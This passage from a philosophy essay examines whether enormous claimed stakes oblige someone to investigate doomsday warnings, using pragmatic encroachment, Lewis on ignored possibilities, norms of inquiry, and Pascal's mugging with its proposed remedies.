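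Kim notes the odd consequence that, on some versions of this view, a person can gain knowledge because more evidence has become harder to get. A scientist who could easily phone a seismologist might not know that the crust will hold, but would come to know it when the phone broke. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggests that Matt does know where the train stops but doesn't know that he knows, and that we judge him more harshly for this when the stakes are high. Goldberg (2020), in *On the epistemic significance of practical reasons to inquire*, questions the motivation for encroachment by pointing to the many practical reasons people have for double-checking and consulting other sources. Matt's appointment in Foxboro may simply be one of these reasons.

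Philosophers who accept encroachment also disagree about whether knowledge depends on the size of the possible loss. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that people lose knowledge when they face long odds, and often when they could trivially check before acting. High stakes usually involve long odds, but long odds can also occur when little is at stake. His example in the chapter *Interests* is Anisa, who has read that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She then plays a game in which she can win the same prize by betting either on that date or on something even more certain, such as two and two making four. Betting on the date would be irrational, and Weatherson concludes that she no longer knows it, though she can lose only the prize. On his account, whether a scientist knows that the stranger is wrong could depend more on how easily she can ask a seismologist than on how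 many people would die.

### Which possibilities people may ignore

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, asks which possibilities of error people may ignore. On his definition, someone knows something if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those the people discussing it are properly ignoring. Without that exception nobody would know much, because no evidence rules out an elaborate enough conspiracy or hallucination.

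One of his rules is that people may not ignore a possibility if they give it, or ought to give it, a sufficiently high credence. The threshold can depend on the stakes: "When error would be especially disastrous, few possibilities may be properly ignored."

The stranger could cite this sentence, but Lewis immediately limits it. Jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the gun, even though convicting an innocent person would be disastrous. They would have to consider it if there were some reason to give it slightly more credence, for instance if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. The stranger's claim about a resonance in the Earth's core is like the dog theory, while a respected colleague's warning about a danger in their own field is more like evidence about the trainer. High stakes lower the credence a possibility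 needs before people must take it seriously, but that credence has to come from something other than the stakes.

Lewis also allows people to ignore what everyone around them ignores, though he stresses that other considerations can easily override this permission. The permission covers most unusual claims, but it has the same weakness as James's appeal to dead hypotheses, since a whole profession can ignore something it ought to take seriously. Another of Lewis's rules is that nobody may properly ignore a possibility that is actually true. If the crust really is about to split, the scientist never knew that it would hold, however reasonable it seemed to throw the letter away. The scientist can't use this rule to decide whether to open the letter, because applying it requires already knowing whether the stranger is right.

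A further rule gives the stranger much more power. People who are thinking about a possibility are not ignoring it, so they can't be properly ignoring it. Once the letter gets the scientist to consider the resonance seriously, the scientist can no longer truly claim to know that the crust will hold, unless the evidence rules the resonance out completely. This effect doesn't depend on the stakes, since a letter predicting that the scientist's shoelace would snap could do the same. Lewis thinks the effect usually wears off when the conversation moves on, but concedes that it may not if the other person is persistent.

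The stranger gains very little by drawing attention to the possibility. Lewis discusses a jury that is considering a far-fetched possibility because the defence lawyer mentioned it. He says that how strongly the jurors should believe in the defendant's guilt, and how they should vote, matter more than whether they can truly claim to know. Similarly, a scientist who can no longer say "I know the crust will hold" may still give the stranger's theory a credence of one in a million, and has no more reason to read the forty pages than before.

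### Who sets the stakes

If high stakes can make a person lose knowledge, it matters whether someone can create those stakes just by asserting them. Suppose that little depends on Hannah's cheque, but a passer-by falsely tells her that she will lose her house unless she pays it in today. Does she stop knowing that the bank will be open tomorrow?

If only the actual stakes count, the lie doesn't affect what she knows, because her house is safe. But if a real repossession notice were lying unopened on her doormat, she would lose her knowledge without noticing any difference. A test that depends on facts unavailable to her can't help her decide whether to go in and ask about Saturday.

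If whether a person knows something depends on the stakes she believes in, a liar could take away a gullible person's knowledge by inventing high stakes, and people could keep their knowledge by not caring about the stakes. Weatherson (2024), in the chapter *Inquiry*, describes someone whose plan will have mildly good results if a certain belief is true and catastrophic results for other people if it is false. The person could easily check the belief but doesn't care about those people and goes ahead. Weatherson thinks that this is reckless and that acting on knowledge is not, so he concludes that the person doesn't know the belief is true. He says the same of someone who cares about the catastrophe but has forgotten that the plan could cause it. Clifford's shipowner also shouldn't gain knowledge by talking himself out of his doubts.

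The best test is probably what a person has good reason to believe is at stake. A passer-by's word about Hannah's mortgage is poor evidence, so on this test the lie would barely affect her. The test would also protect people from cranks who invent consequences, but not from the stranger, who is right that everyone would die if the crust split but wrong about whether it will. Anyone can find a false theory that would have terrible consequences if it were true, so assessing the stakes can't replace assessing the evidence.

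Giving up knowledge whenever someone mentions a catastrophe can itself do harm. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* criticises the assumption that suspending judgment is safe, citing the harm done by scepticism about vaccines and climate change. It argues that suspending judgment needs as much justification as belief. For example, if a campaigner claimed that a vaccine would sterilise the next generation, and parents responded by ceasing to believe that the vaccine was safe, some of them would leave their children unprotected.

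### When a question may be closed

A related view holds that stakes matter because they affect whether people may treat a question as settled. It starts from Jane Friedman's account of inquiry, on which believing something means treating the question as settled and inquiring means having a questioning attitude towards it. Friedman counts suspending judgment as a questioning attitude too. Someone who suspends judgment about whether the bank will be open wants to answer that question, much as a curious person does.

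A question's importance or interest is a good reason to be curious about it. If curiosity is a form of suspended judgment, then importance is also a reason to suspend judgment, and can be weighed against the evidence for a belief. Hannah's mortgage makes the bank's opening hours matter more to her, so she has a stronger reason to suspend judgment about them. When that reason outweighs her evidence, she should no longer believe that the bank will be open. Philosophers call this zetetic encroachment, after the Greek for "seek". Applied to doomsday claims, it would mean that the prospect of extinction could be a reason to suspend judgment even when the evidence would otherwise settle the question.

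Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan have extended the idea to unimportant questions. They discuss Martha, who needs to count the windows of the Chrysler Building and has a blue car in front of her. She has excellent evidence that the car is blue, but they argue that she is not permitted to form the belief because the question is so unimportant to her at that moment. If the view implies this, that counts against the view, because Martha would hardly be irrational to notice the colour of a car.

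A direct objection is that reasons favour one option over another, and that supporters of the view have compared the wrong options. The importance of a question is a reason to be curious about it instead of leaving it open and ignoring it, but not a reason to leave it open instead of believing the answer that the evidence supports. This fits the two letters well. A seismologist with overwhelming evidence that the crust will hold has no reason to doubt it merely because the question is important, but someone who is unsure whether AI could cause extinction has good reason not to ignore the question.

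Another objection is that curiosity comes in degrees, and that mild and strong curiosity about the bank's opening hours are both ways of suspending judgment. The objector claims that Hannah has as much reason to be mildly curious when the stakes are low as to be strongly curious when they are high, because each response fits the stakes. If so, raising the stakes changes how curious she should be but doesn't strengthen her overall reason to suspend judgment.

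A defender could reply that mild curiosity is compatible with belief and that only strong curiosity rules it out. But then, once curiosity is strong, raising the stakes further should make no difference. If someone threatened to kill Hannah's family unless the money arrived, she would need no more evidence than she did to save her house, whereas supporters of encroachment expect her to need more. The objection is still weaker than the one about pairs of options. The two reasons may not be equally strong, since indifference to whether everyone will die seems a worse failing than indifference to Saturday opening hours.

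### Checking what one already knows

Weatherson accepts that knowledge depends on people's interests but rejects Friedman's claim that it is a mistake to inquire into something one has settled. He thinks a belief is primarily a starting point for other inquiries, so people can still have good reasons to check it. For example, someone who knows from an excellent scale that a bag of coffee beans weighs 24 grams may wonder whether the scale still works. They can't test it by reasoning that the scale reads 24 grams, the beans weigh 24 grams, and the scale is therefore accurate. A second scale would be a proper test, even if it was slightly worse, because it could give a different reading.

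Weatherson applies this to an example that the philosopher Jessica Brown raised against views like his. A surgeon saw a patient in the morning and knows which kidney is diseased, but checks the notes again before operating. Brown concludes that people can know something without being entitled to act on it. Weatherson replies that the surgeon has a different reason to check, because surgeons sometimes misremember, the notes would reveal the mistake, and a rule that they must always look does more good than harm. A surgeon who had looked at the notes every minute for sixteen minutes would have no such reason to look a seventeenth time, even though the stakes would be just as high.

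A scientist who says "I know the crust won't split" may be right and still have a reason to check, if the check could reveal a mistake that the scientist might really have made. Weatherson treats disagreement with an equally well-informed person as a reason to re-examine a belief by a different method, though not to abandon it. Someone who has already double-checked in this way usually needn't do so again. A computer scientist who has dismissed the danger from AI might therefore have reason to work through a colleague's argument that the danger is real, but not to do so again for every colleague who repeats it.

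Weatherson adds that what people know depends on what they ought to be inquiring into, as well as on what they are inquiring into. He imagines two people who each make a decision that puts others at risk, relying on an assumption they could have checked. One was busy with a rescue and the other was looking at social media. On his theory, the rescuer knows the assumption is true and the other person doesn't, even if they have the same evidence.

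### What kind of "ought"

A scientist might receive the colleague's warning about AI, refuse to open the reading list and feel no curiosity about it. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, this person has done wrong.

Friedman proposes, as an epistemic norm, that people who want to answer a question ought to take the necessary steps to answer it. This can conflict with the norm, which epistemologists usually accept, that people are always permitted to learn what their evidence shows. Someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building, for example, must ignore other evidence for an hour to finish. A scientist who left the reading list unopened to finish another investigation could therefore defend that choice on epistemic grounds. But Friedman's norm applies only to people who want an answer, so a scientist who has no wish to know whether AI is dangerous doesn't violate it by not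 investigating.

Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, denies that anyone has an epistemic duty to gather evidence or to investigate weighty subjects. He thinks norms of inquiry concern what people should do, all things considered. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly's point that wanting to go to heaven can be a reason to look for evidence that God exists, but nobody can believe in God on the basis of that desire. Similarly, the prospect of extinction can be a reason to read about AI without being a reason to believe that AI will kill everyone. The scientist who refuses to read may be acting badly while still believing what the available evidence supports.

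Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, also thinks that norms of inquiry are practical. A gardener who wants vegetables ought to water them, but that doesn't require a special category of horticultural norms. Similarly, inquiry doesn't come under epistemic norms just because it aims at knowledge. If it did, there might be epistemic duties to sleep well and eat sandwiches, since tired and hungry people inquire badly. The philosopher Christoph Kelp answers that inquiry is special because it always involves trying to find something out, whereas people can go to the grocery shop for all sorts of reasons. Falbo replies that the same is true of chess, archery and snooker, which have their own aims, and that it would be excessive to give each its own category of norms.

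Flores and Woodard infer epistemic norms from how people criticise one another, and they recognise epistemic criticism by its effect on trust. When someone makes an epistemic mistake, others trust that person less as a source of information. For example, Claire gets all her nutrition news from one unreliable website and believes its claim that coconut oil is good in coffee, which happens to have scientific support. Once her friends learned where she got it, they would trust her less about nutrition even though she was right. But they wouldn't trust her less as a source just because she had told a purely moral lie for someone else's benefit. Flores and Woodard use the same idea to answer the worry about sandwiches. If a hungry architect makes a careless calculation, his colleagues criticise him for not checking it rather than for skipping lunch.

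On this account, a scientist who refuses to open the reading list and then calls the warning nonsense deserves less trust on the subject, even if the warning is nonsense. The account applies less clearly to a scientist who offers no opinion, since Flores and Woodard suggest that people may acquire duties to gather evidence by taking a stance. McWilliams, in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, finds a narrower duty that should be acceptable even to philosophers who think that the only epistemic duty is to believe what one's evidence supports. When evidence is complex, people have to think it through to see what it supports, and this thinking is sometimes a way of gathering more evidence. This duty would apply to a scientist who had read everything on the list without working out whether the arguments succeeded.

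The practical accounts better explain why the number of deaths should matter. If Claire made her mistake about extinction, it would be the same kind of mistake, and her friends would have the same kind of reason to distrust her, but she might do more harm. If the stakes argument supports a duty that grows with the size of the catastrophe, that duty is mainly practical or moral.

### From losing knowledge to having a duty

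Suppose pragmatic encroachment is true, and the prospect of extinction means the scientist doesn't know that the colleague's warning is false. The scientist can then no longer dismiss the warning by saying "I know it's wrong." But this doesn't yet create a duty to investigate, because people can stop believing something without looking into it. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the galaxy is odd or even, and no one is obliged to find out. Someone might also leave a question open after concluding that no evidence they could get would answer it.

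Hannah's case has the same gap. If her house depends on the bank opening on Saturday and she doesn't know that it will, she shouldn't drive home as if she did. She could go in and ask about the opening hours, but she could also pay in the cheque, which would protect her house without her finding out whether the bank opens on Saturday.

The stakes argument can get from lost knowledge to a duty to investigate only with its third premise, about what checking could change, or a separate premise that the person owes it to others to look. Weatherson's account can't supply either premise. On that account, the person looking at social media lacks knowledge partly because they already ought to have checked, so using that lack of knowledge to prove that they ought to check would be circular.

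## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes

Someone who can no longer claim to know that the crust will hold still thinks there is some chance it won't, and the stranger can multiply that chance by as many deaths as he likes. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff or loss seems to oblige someone to comply with an absurd demand.

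### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, came up with the name. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a man who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

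One well-known way of setting priors makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest full description is. But the mugger can threaten vastly more deaths by adding only a few symbols to the description, so the number of deaths grows far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would take the threat seriously, whereas a person would laugh. He had no solution, but wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". The crank objection relies on the same instinct.

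In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which contains ten livres, in return for double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He admits that perhaps one such person in a thousand would keep the promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and be able to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion.

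Pascal loses his wallet by giving that answer. He values its contents at one happy day, so at that credence a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, a net gain of 99. If Pascal's credence had been a million times smaller, the mugger could have promised a million times as many days, and the expected gain would have been the same. Pascal did better with the 20,000 livres, when he lowered his credence as the promise grew.

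### An hour instead of a wallet

Suppose the mugger wants an hour of Pascal's time instead. He has a pamphlet on how to stop a disaster in the Seventh Dimension that will otherwise kill 1,000 quadrillion people. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the disaster is real and that his reading the pamphlet would prevent it. By the same arithmetic, an hour of reading saves 100 lives on average.

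This is more tempting than the original offer because it takes only an hour, and Pascal can read the pamphlet without believing any of it. Refusing to spend an hour on a question of life and death would also look more closed-minded than refusing to hand over his wallet. Pascal may also remember Good's theorem about free evidence, and think that an hour is a small enough loss for the theorem to apply.

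But when the hour is over, the mugger can produce a second pamphlet. If the first one made Pascal a hundred times more sceptical, the second can describe a hundred times as many deaths. Each request takes only an hour and the arithmetic never justifies refusing, so the mugger could take up all the time Pascal has left.

The town council never had reason to pay more for an inspection than the precaution would cost. Pascal has no such limit, because only the pamphlet explains how to stop the disaster, and he can't take any precaution without reading it. The value of reading it therefore keeps rising with the claimed number of deaths. By this reasoning, people have more reason to spend time on a crank who keeps the remedy secret than on one who states it in the first line.

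In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger without magical powers approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks him to buy a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions could, with infinitesimal likelihood, affect it.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any general rule that lets Pascal ignore such tiny chances has unwelcome implications. In their main example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. This seems an excellent trade. The devil then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket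 for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies almost at once.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any prize, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than having the first prize for certain.
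- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the size of a prize, however great, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: one option can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

A reckless person makes all 50,000 trades, while a timid person stops at some point and turns down a vastly better prize because it is very slightly less likely. Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but might then pay the devil a small fee for each trade and a large one to get the original ticket back.

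The same problem arises for losses, which are what matter for warnings. A person who is reckless about losses would accept a thousand years of suffering for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period. The stranger relies on this attitude when he adds future generations to his list of victims. For a person who is timid about losses, beyond some point, making a catastrophe worse can't outweigh a tiny reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are even stronger against timidity about losses than against timidity about prizes.

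### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

The most natural way to be timid is to set a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day to Pascal, whatever the mugger promised. But a limit of a trillion trillion days would be too high, and Pascal would still hand over his wallet.

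Buchak's theory lets cautious people give less weight to improbable gains, but they would still need a limit. If Pascal squared his probabilities, for example, one in 10 quadrillion would become one in 100 million trillion trillion. That is still more than zero, so the mugger would only have to promise more.

A limit on value is plausible for one person's pleasures, since even happy people might eventually get bored, but much less plausible for other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in other galaxies, the world could already be close to the upper limit. Greatly improving the lives of the billion or so people in extreme poverty would then have trivial value. A limit on how bad suffering can be has equally strange results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an enormous number of people suffer for a year or one person has an enjoyable day.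 If the suffering is already near the limit, it would be worth raising the number of victims to 10⁸⁰ to give that person a second enjoyable day.

They also give an argument against timidity that doesn't involve limits. A machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws a golden ticket, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. An engineer could redesign it to save 10,000, but the new machine would fail one time in a hundred and then save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. A further redesign, with the same failure rate, would save 100,000, or 998 if the machine failed. After a thousand such redesigns, the machine saves a vast number of people when it works and nobody when it fails. If every step was worth taking, then a 9.9 per cent chance of saving that vast number is better than a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Someone who is timid about this choice must therefore object to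 one of the steps.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a simpler rule of ignoring very improbable cases. He was trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the game seems worth any price, although three quarters of players win $4 or less. Bernoulli's rule removes the long runs of tails from the calculation.

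In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends a modern version, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Pascal could then refuse to hand over his wallet or spend an hour on the claim without disputing the mugger's figures.

Almost any risk is made up of smaller ones, which is a problem for rules that ignore small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Both missiles have a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't ignore the risk and mustn't fire.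 Doris's would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, with a 0.2 per cent chance of each. Both chances fall below the cutoff, so she may fire, although her test is just as dangerous as his. Barrington notes that people could divide even a very large risk into enough parts to ignore all of it.

Small risks can also add up to a large one over time. By one rough estimate for Britain, a person who crosses a road without looking has about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignored any risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and after crossing a road once a day for eighty years would have had about a one-in-five chance of being seriously hurt. Similarly, if a scientist ignores a thousand letters, each with an independent warning that has a one-in-100,000 chance of being right, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one was right.

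Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by considering the chance that things will turn out at least as badly as a given outcome, rather than the chance of that exact outcome, and ignoring only outcomes for which this chance falls below the cutoff. Doris would then have to count the building with 99 people, because there is a 0.4 per cent chance that her missile will kill 99 or more. But improving one life with a probability barely above the cutoff would be at least as good as improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability barely below it, which is also absurd. Nor does the change help the pedestrian, who faces each crossing as a separate decision, unless he thinks of them all as one policy.

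Barrington adds that people who treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero can't rank the risks that fall below it, even when one is much more likely than another or would be a far larger catastrophe. A scientist with such a rule would have no reason to read about a one-in-a-billion danger rather than a one-in-a-trillion danger, even if reading about either took only a minute.

### Accepting the conclusion

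Some philosophers accept recklessness, also called fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) starts from a choice between donating $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The second will spend it on speculative research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, which has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, and would be even if the number of lives at stake were finite but large enough.

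He concedes that this seems absurd, but doubts that people's instincts about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

He mainly argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. Their choices can also depend on events they can't affect, so someone deciding which charity to support might first need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. And they will often rank two options one way while knowing that they would rank them the other way if they learned more. This last problem is awkward for anyone who rejects fanaticism in order to be sensible about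 evidence.

A fanatic can still refuse to hand over the wallet if a larger promise is sufficiently less likely to be true, or if refusing is just as likely to bring the reward. But someone whose credence stays fixed as the promise grows, as Pascal's did, has no defence. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any guaranteed finite payoff. On such a theory, if the stranger promised an infinite reward for reading his letter, reading it would be better than reading a list that was certain to save everyone alive.

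Even people who reject recklessness may find it hard to avoid. Suppose a scientist thinks recklessness is probably wrong but gives it a 1 per cent chance of being right, and handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the scientist must then be reckless too, because the largest prizes matter so much under the reckless theory that even a small credence in it is enough to determine the choice.

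### Rival catastrophes

Another reply is that the mugger's arithmetic is correct but leaves out possible outcomes that count against complying. Critics of Pascal's wager have long made a similar objection: there are many possible gods, and one of them might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe in order to be safe.

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes a similar objection by the philosopher Neil Manson to the "catastrophe principle", his name for the idea that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies precautions. Manson argues that the precautions might also lead to catastrophe. The stranger's drilling might itself split the crust. Giving up fossil fuels might conceivably cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

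Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use the same idea to defend Pascal's refusal to hand over his wallet. A stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. On their account, the mugger's trick is to draw Pascal's attention to the remote benefits of paying, so that he overlooks the equally remote benefits of not paying.

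Yudkowsky had already doubted that this would work, because the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. Suppose Pascal's credence that he will be rewarded for refusing is 1 per cent smaller than his credence that he will be rewarded for paying. If either reward would be 1,000 quadrillion days, the difference in expected value is one day, which is exactly what the wallet is worth to him. If the rewards were any larger, he should pay. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that the two probabilities must differ, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

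Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's claim may even count against him. Someone with unlimited powers would have little reason to want a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that he lacks those powers. This is a good reason to refuse the mugger but a weaker one to refuse the stranger, because someone who had really discovered that the crust was about to split would need other people to read the calculations. We would therefore expect an honest discoverer, as well as a crank, to ask for an hour.

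Cancellation is also a weaker objection to a request to investigate than to a request to act. Suppose a geologist thinks that drilling is exactly as likely to destroy the world as to save it. Drilling then has no expected benefit, but finding out which it would do could be extremely valuable, because she could then drill only if it would help. To justify throwing the letter away, she would also have to assume that reading it is as likely to mislead her as to inform her. That assumption is believable for forty pages that nobody can test, but it would be odd for an engineer's inspection of a dam.

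When evidence favours one side, the possibilities no longer cancel. In Hiller and Hasan's example, the emissions from driving a car have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the risk counts against a frivolous drive. Pascal is also right to step back if he thinks the mugger might knock him out, because stepping back makes that less likely and creates no matching danger. Similarly, lowering a reservoir could conceivably damage a dam, but a council that has seen a crack in the wall has more reason to fear leaving the water where it is.

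Turner and Hartzell note that Manson's objection is aimed at a principle that requires only that harm be possible, with no evidence for it. A principle that required some preliminary evidence of harm would avoid the objection. But if it required too much evidence, it would no longer apply to the uncertain dangers that people wanted it to cover.

### When a small probability is Pascalian

Not every small probability is suspect. Few people think that pilots and astronomers are falling for Pascal's mugging when they prepare for unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Airlines still train pilots to land with one engine, and pilots still plan before each take-off what they will do if an engine stops. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although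 the chance of one hitting the Earth in a given century is between about one in a million and one in 10 million.

Some people who work on extinction risks conclude that a probability of one in a million or more doesn't raise Pascal's problem. Airlines may spend too much on preventing risks that small, but to show this, a critic would have to compare the costs with the lives saved, not just say that one in a million is too small to matter. Such examples suggest only that people can safely treat probabilities down to about one in a million in the ordinary way. They don't show how to treat a probability of one in 10⁶⁰.

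A probability can also be well below one in a million without being Pascalian, if there is good evidence for it. In a close election with 40 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result might be somewhere between one in 4 million and one in 40 million. A voter who cares about everyone affected can still have good reason to vote, because the benefit grows with the population, and polls and past results support the estimate. Pascal had no such evidence for his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion. He could as easily have said one in 10 quintillion, which would have made the offer worth a tenth of a day instead of 100 days.

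The distinction matters for individuals deciding whether to investigate, because one person's reading seldom has much chance of averting a catastrophe, even a fairly likely one. A scientist who gives a danger a credence of 1 per cent might have only a one-in-a-million chance of helping to prevent it if it is real. The combined probability is one in 100 million, smaller than most people's chance of deciding an election. If the scientist can base both figures on evidence, such as how often research on similar dangers has led to precautions, this is an ordinary calculation with a small probability.

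The crank objection therefore succeeds against credences that are far below one in a million and rest only on the thought that the claim can't be ruled out. In these cases the argument for investigating depends entirely on the claimed stakes, and claiming more victims can offset any amount of doubt. The objection succeeds against the stranger's letter, since both of the scientist's one-in-a-million figures were guesses. It fails against a credence of 1 per cent, or even one in 10,000, that rests on evidence. People who work on AI risk mostly hold credences well above one in 10,000, but a credence of 1 per cent can be a guess too. A sceptic who thinks it is one should argue that the figure is too high, because calling the argument Pascal's mugging wouldn't answer it if the figure were right.

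## Whether a larger claimed catastrophe is less likely to be true

A sceptic can argue that a credence is too high because the claimed catastrophe is so large. If people should doubt large catastrophes more than small ones, the stranger may lose as much as he gains by adding victims to his letter, depending on how quickly the doubt grows with the number of victims.

### How fast credence has to fall

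Suppose a reader's credence in a prediction of N deaths is proportional to N^−α. The expected number of deaths is N times the credence, so it is proportional to N^(1−α). If α is below 1, exaggerating the death toll still makes the claim more important. If α is exactly 1, the extra deaths and the extra doubt cancel. If α is above 1, exaggerating makes the claim less important.

The table gives the expected deaths for a reader whose credence is one in a million when the claim is that 1,000 people will die.

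| α | 1,000 deaths claimed | 100,000 claimed | 10 million claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |

Any disaster that kills at least 100,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so nobody should think the larger disaster more likely than the smaller one. But the two credences could be almost equal, so logic alone doesn't determine the value of α.

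Penalising complicated hypotheses doesn't make credence fall fast enough either, as Yudkowsky showed with his mugger example. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves this mathematically. De Blanc (2009) concludes in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that someone who has such a prior and sets no limit on how much an outcome can matter may be unable to rank any courses of action by expected utility. The simplest remedy he suggests is to set such a limit.

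Pascal could also just choose a credence that falls faster. In a dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, he tells the mugger that his credence in getting x days of bliss is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, whatever x is. The mugger answers that 2^x of his friends are silently promising x days each. Pascal's expected reward is now unlimited, so he replaces x with 2^x in his formula. When the mugger asks why, Pascal admits that his only reason is that he wants to keep his wallet.

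### Whether larger promises are harder to keep

In a 2009 reply to Bostrom's version of the mugging, the philosopher Peter Baumann suggested that Pascal's credence in the mugger's honesty should fall as the promise grows. Ordinary promises work this way, and Pascal reasoned similarly when he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that Pascal's credence should depend on whether the mugger has magic, not on the amount promised, because someone who can conjure up a quadrillion happy days can presumably conjure up a thousand quadrillion.

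The objection applies to the stranger's letter too. If a resonance can split the crust, it will kill eight billion people about as surely as it will kill eight million. Adding the next thousand generations to the victims requires only one more premise, that humanity would otherwise have survived for about 25,000 years. A reader who thinks this premise is as likely as not should halve their credence, but the claimed number of victims grows about a thousandfold. This is equivalent to an α of about 0.1, and the expected number of deaths still rises about 500-fold.

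### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for credence to fall in exact proportion to the stakes. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. The reason is that few people can decide what happens to a great many others. Suppose at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and at most ten events can decide any one person's fate. Then someone picked at random from everyone who ever lives has at most a 100/N chance of being among those who decide the fate of N people.

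Hanson's argument is about influence, so the number of people at risk doesn't make the crust less likely to split. It implies that this scientist is unlikely to be the one person alive whose afternoon of reading could save everyone. The original calculation put that chance at one in a million if the theory is true. With eight billion people at risk, the penalty limits it to one in 80 million.

If the scientist still gives the theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, reading the letter is now worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, or about a day and a half. Adding future generations no longer increases this value, because the chance of saving them falls as their number rises. But a day and a half is still more than an afternoon. The penalty stops the stranger from gaining by exaggerating, but it doesn't show that his first request was unreasonable.

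Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a customer who gives the mugger's promise to save N people a credence of 1/N. Five dollars would then save one life on average, which is such a good bargain that the customer asks whether a penny would save a five-hundredth as many people. Yudkowsky concludes that people need a complexity penalty as well as a leverage penalty.

### Evidence too weak for any claim

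Yudkowsky's main worry is that a strict leverage penalty would make people ignore overwhelming evidence. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The listener assigns the claim a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, but the listener still refuses, because nothing a human could see or hear would be strong enough evidence to overcome such a low prior.

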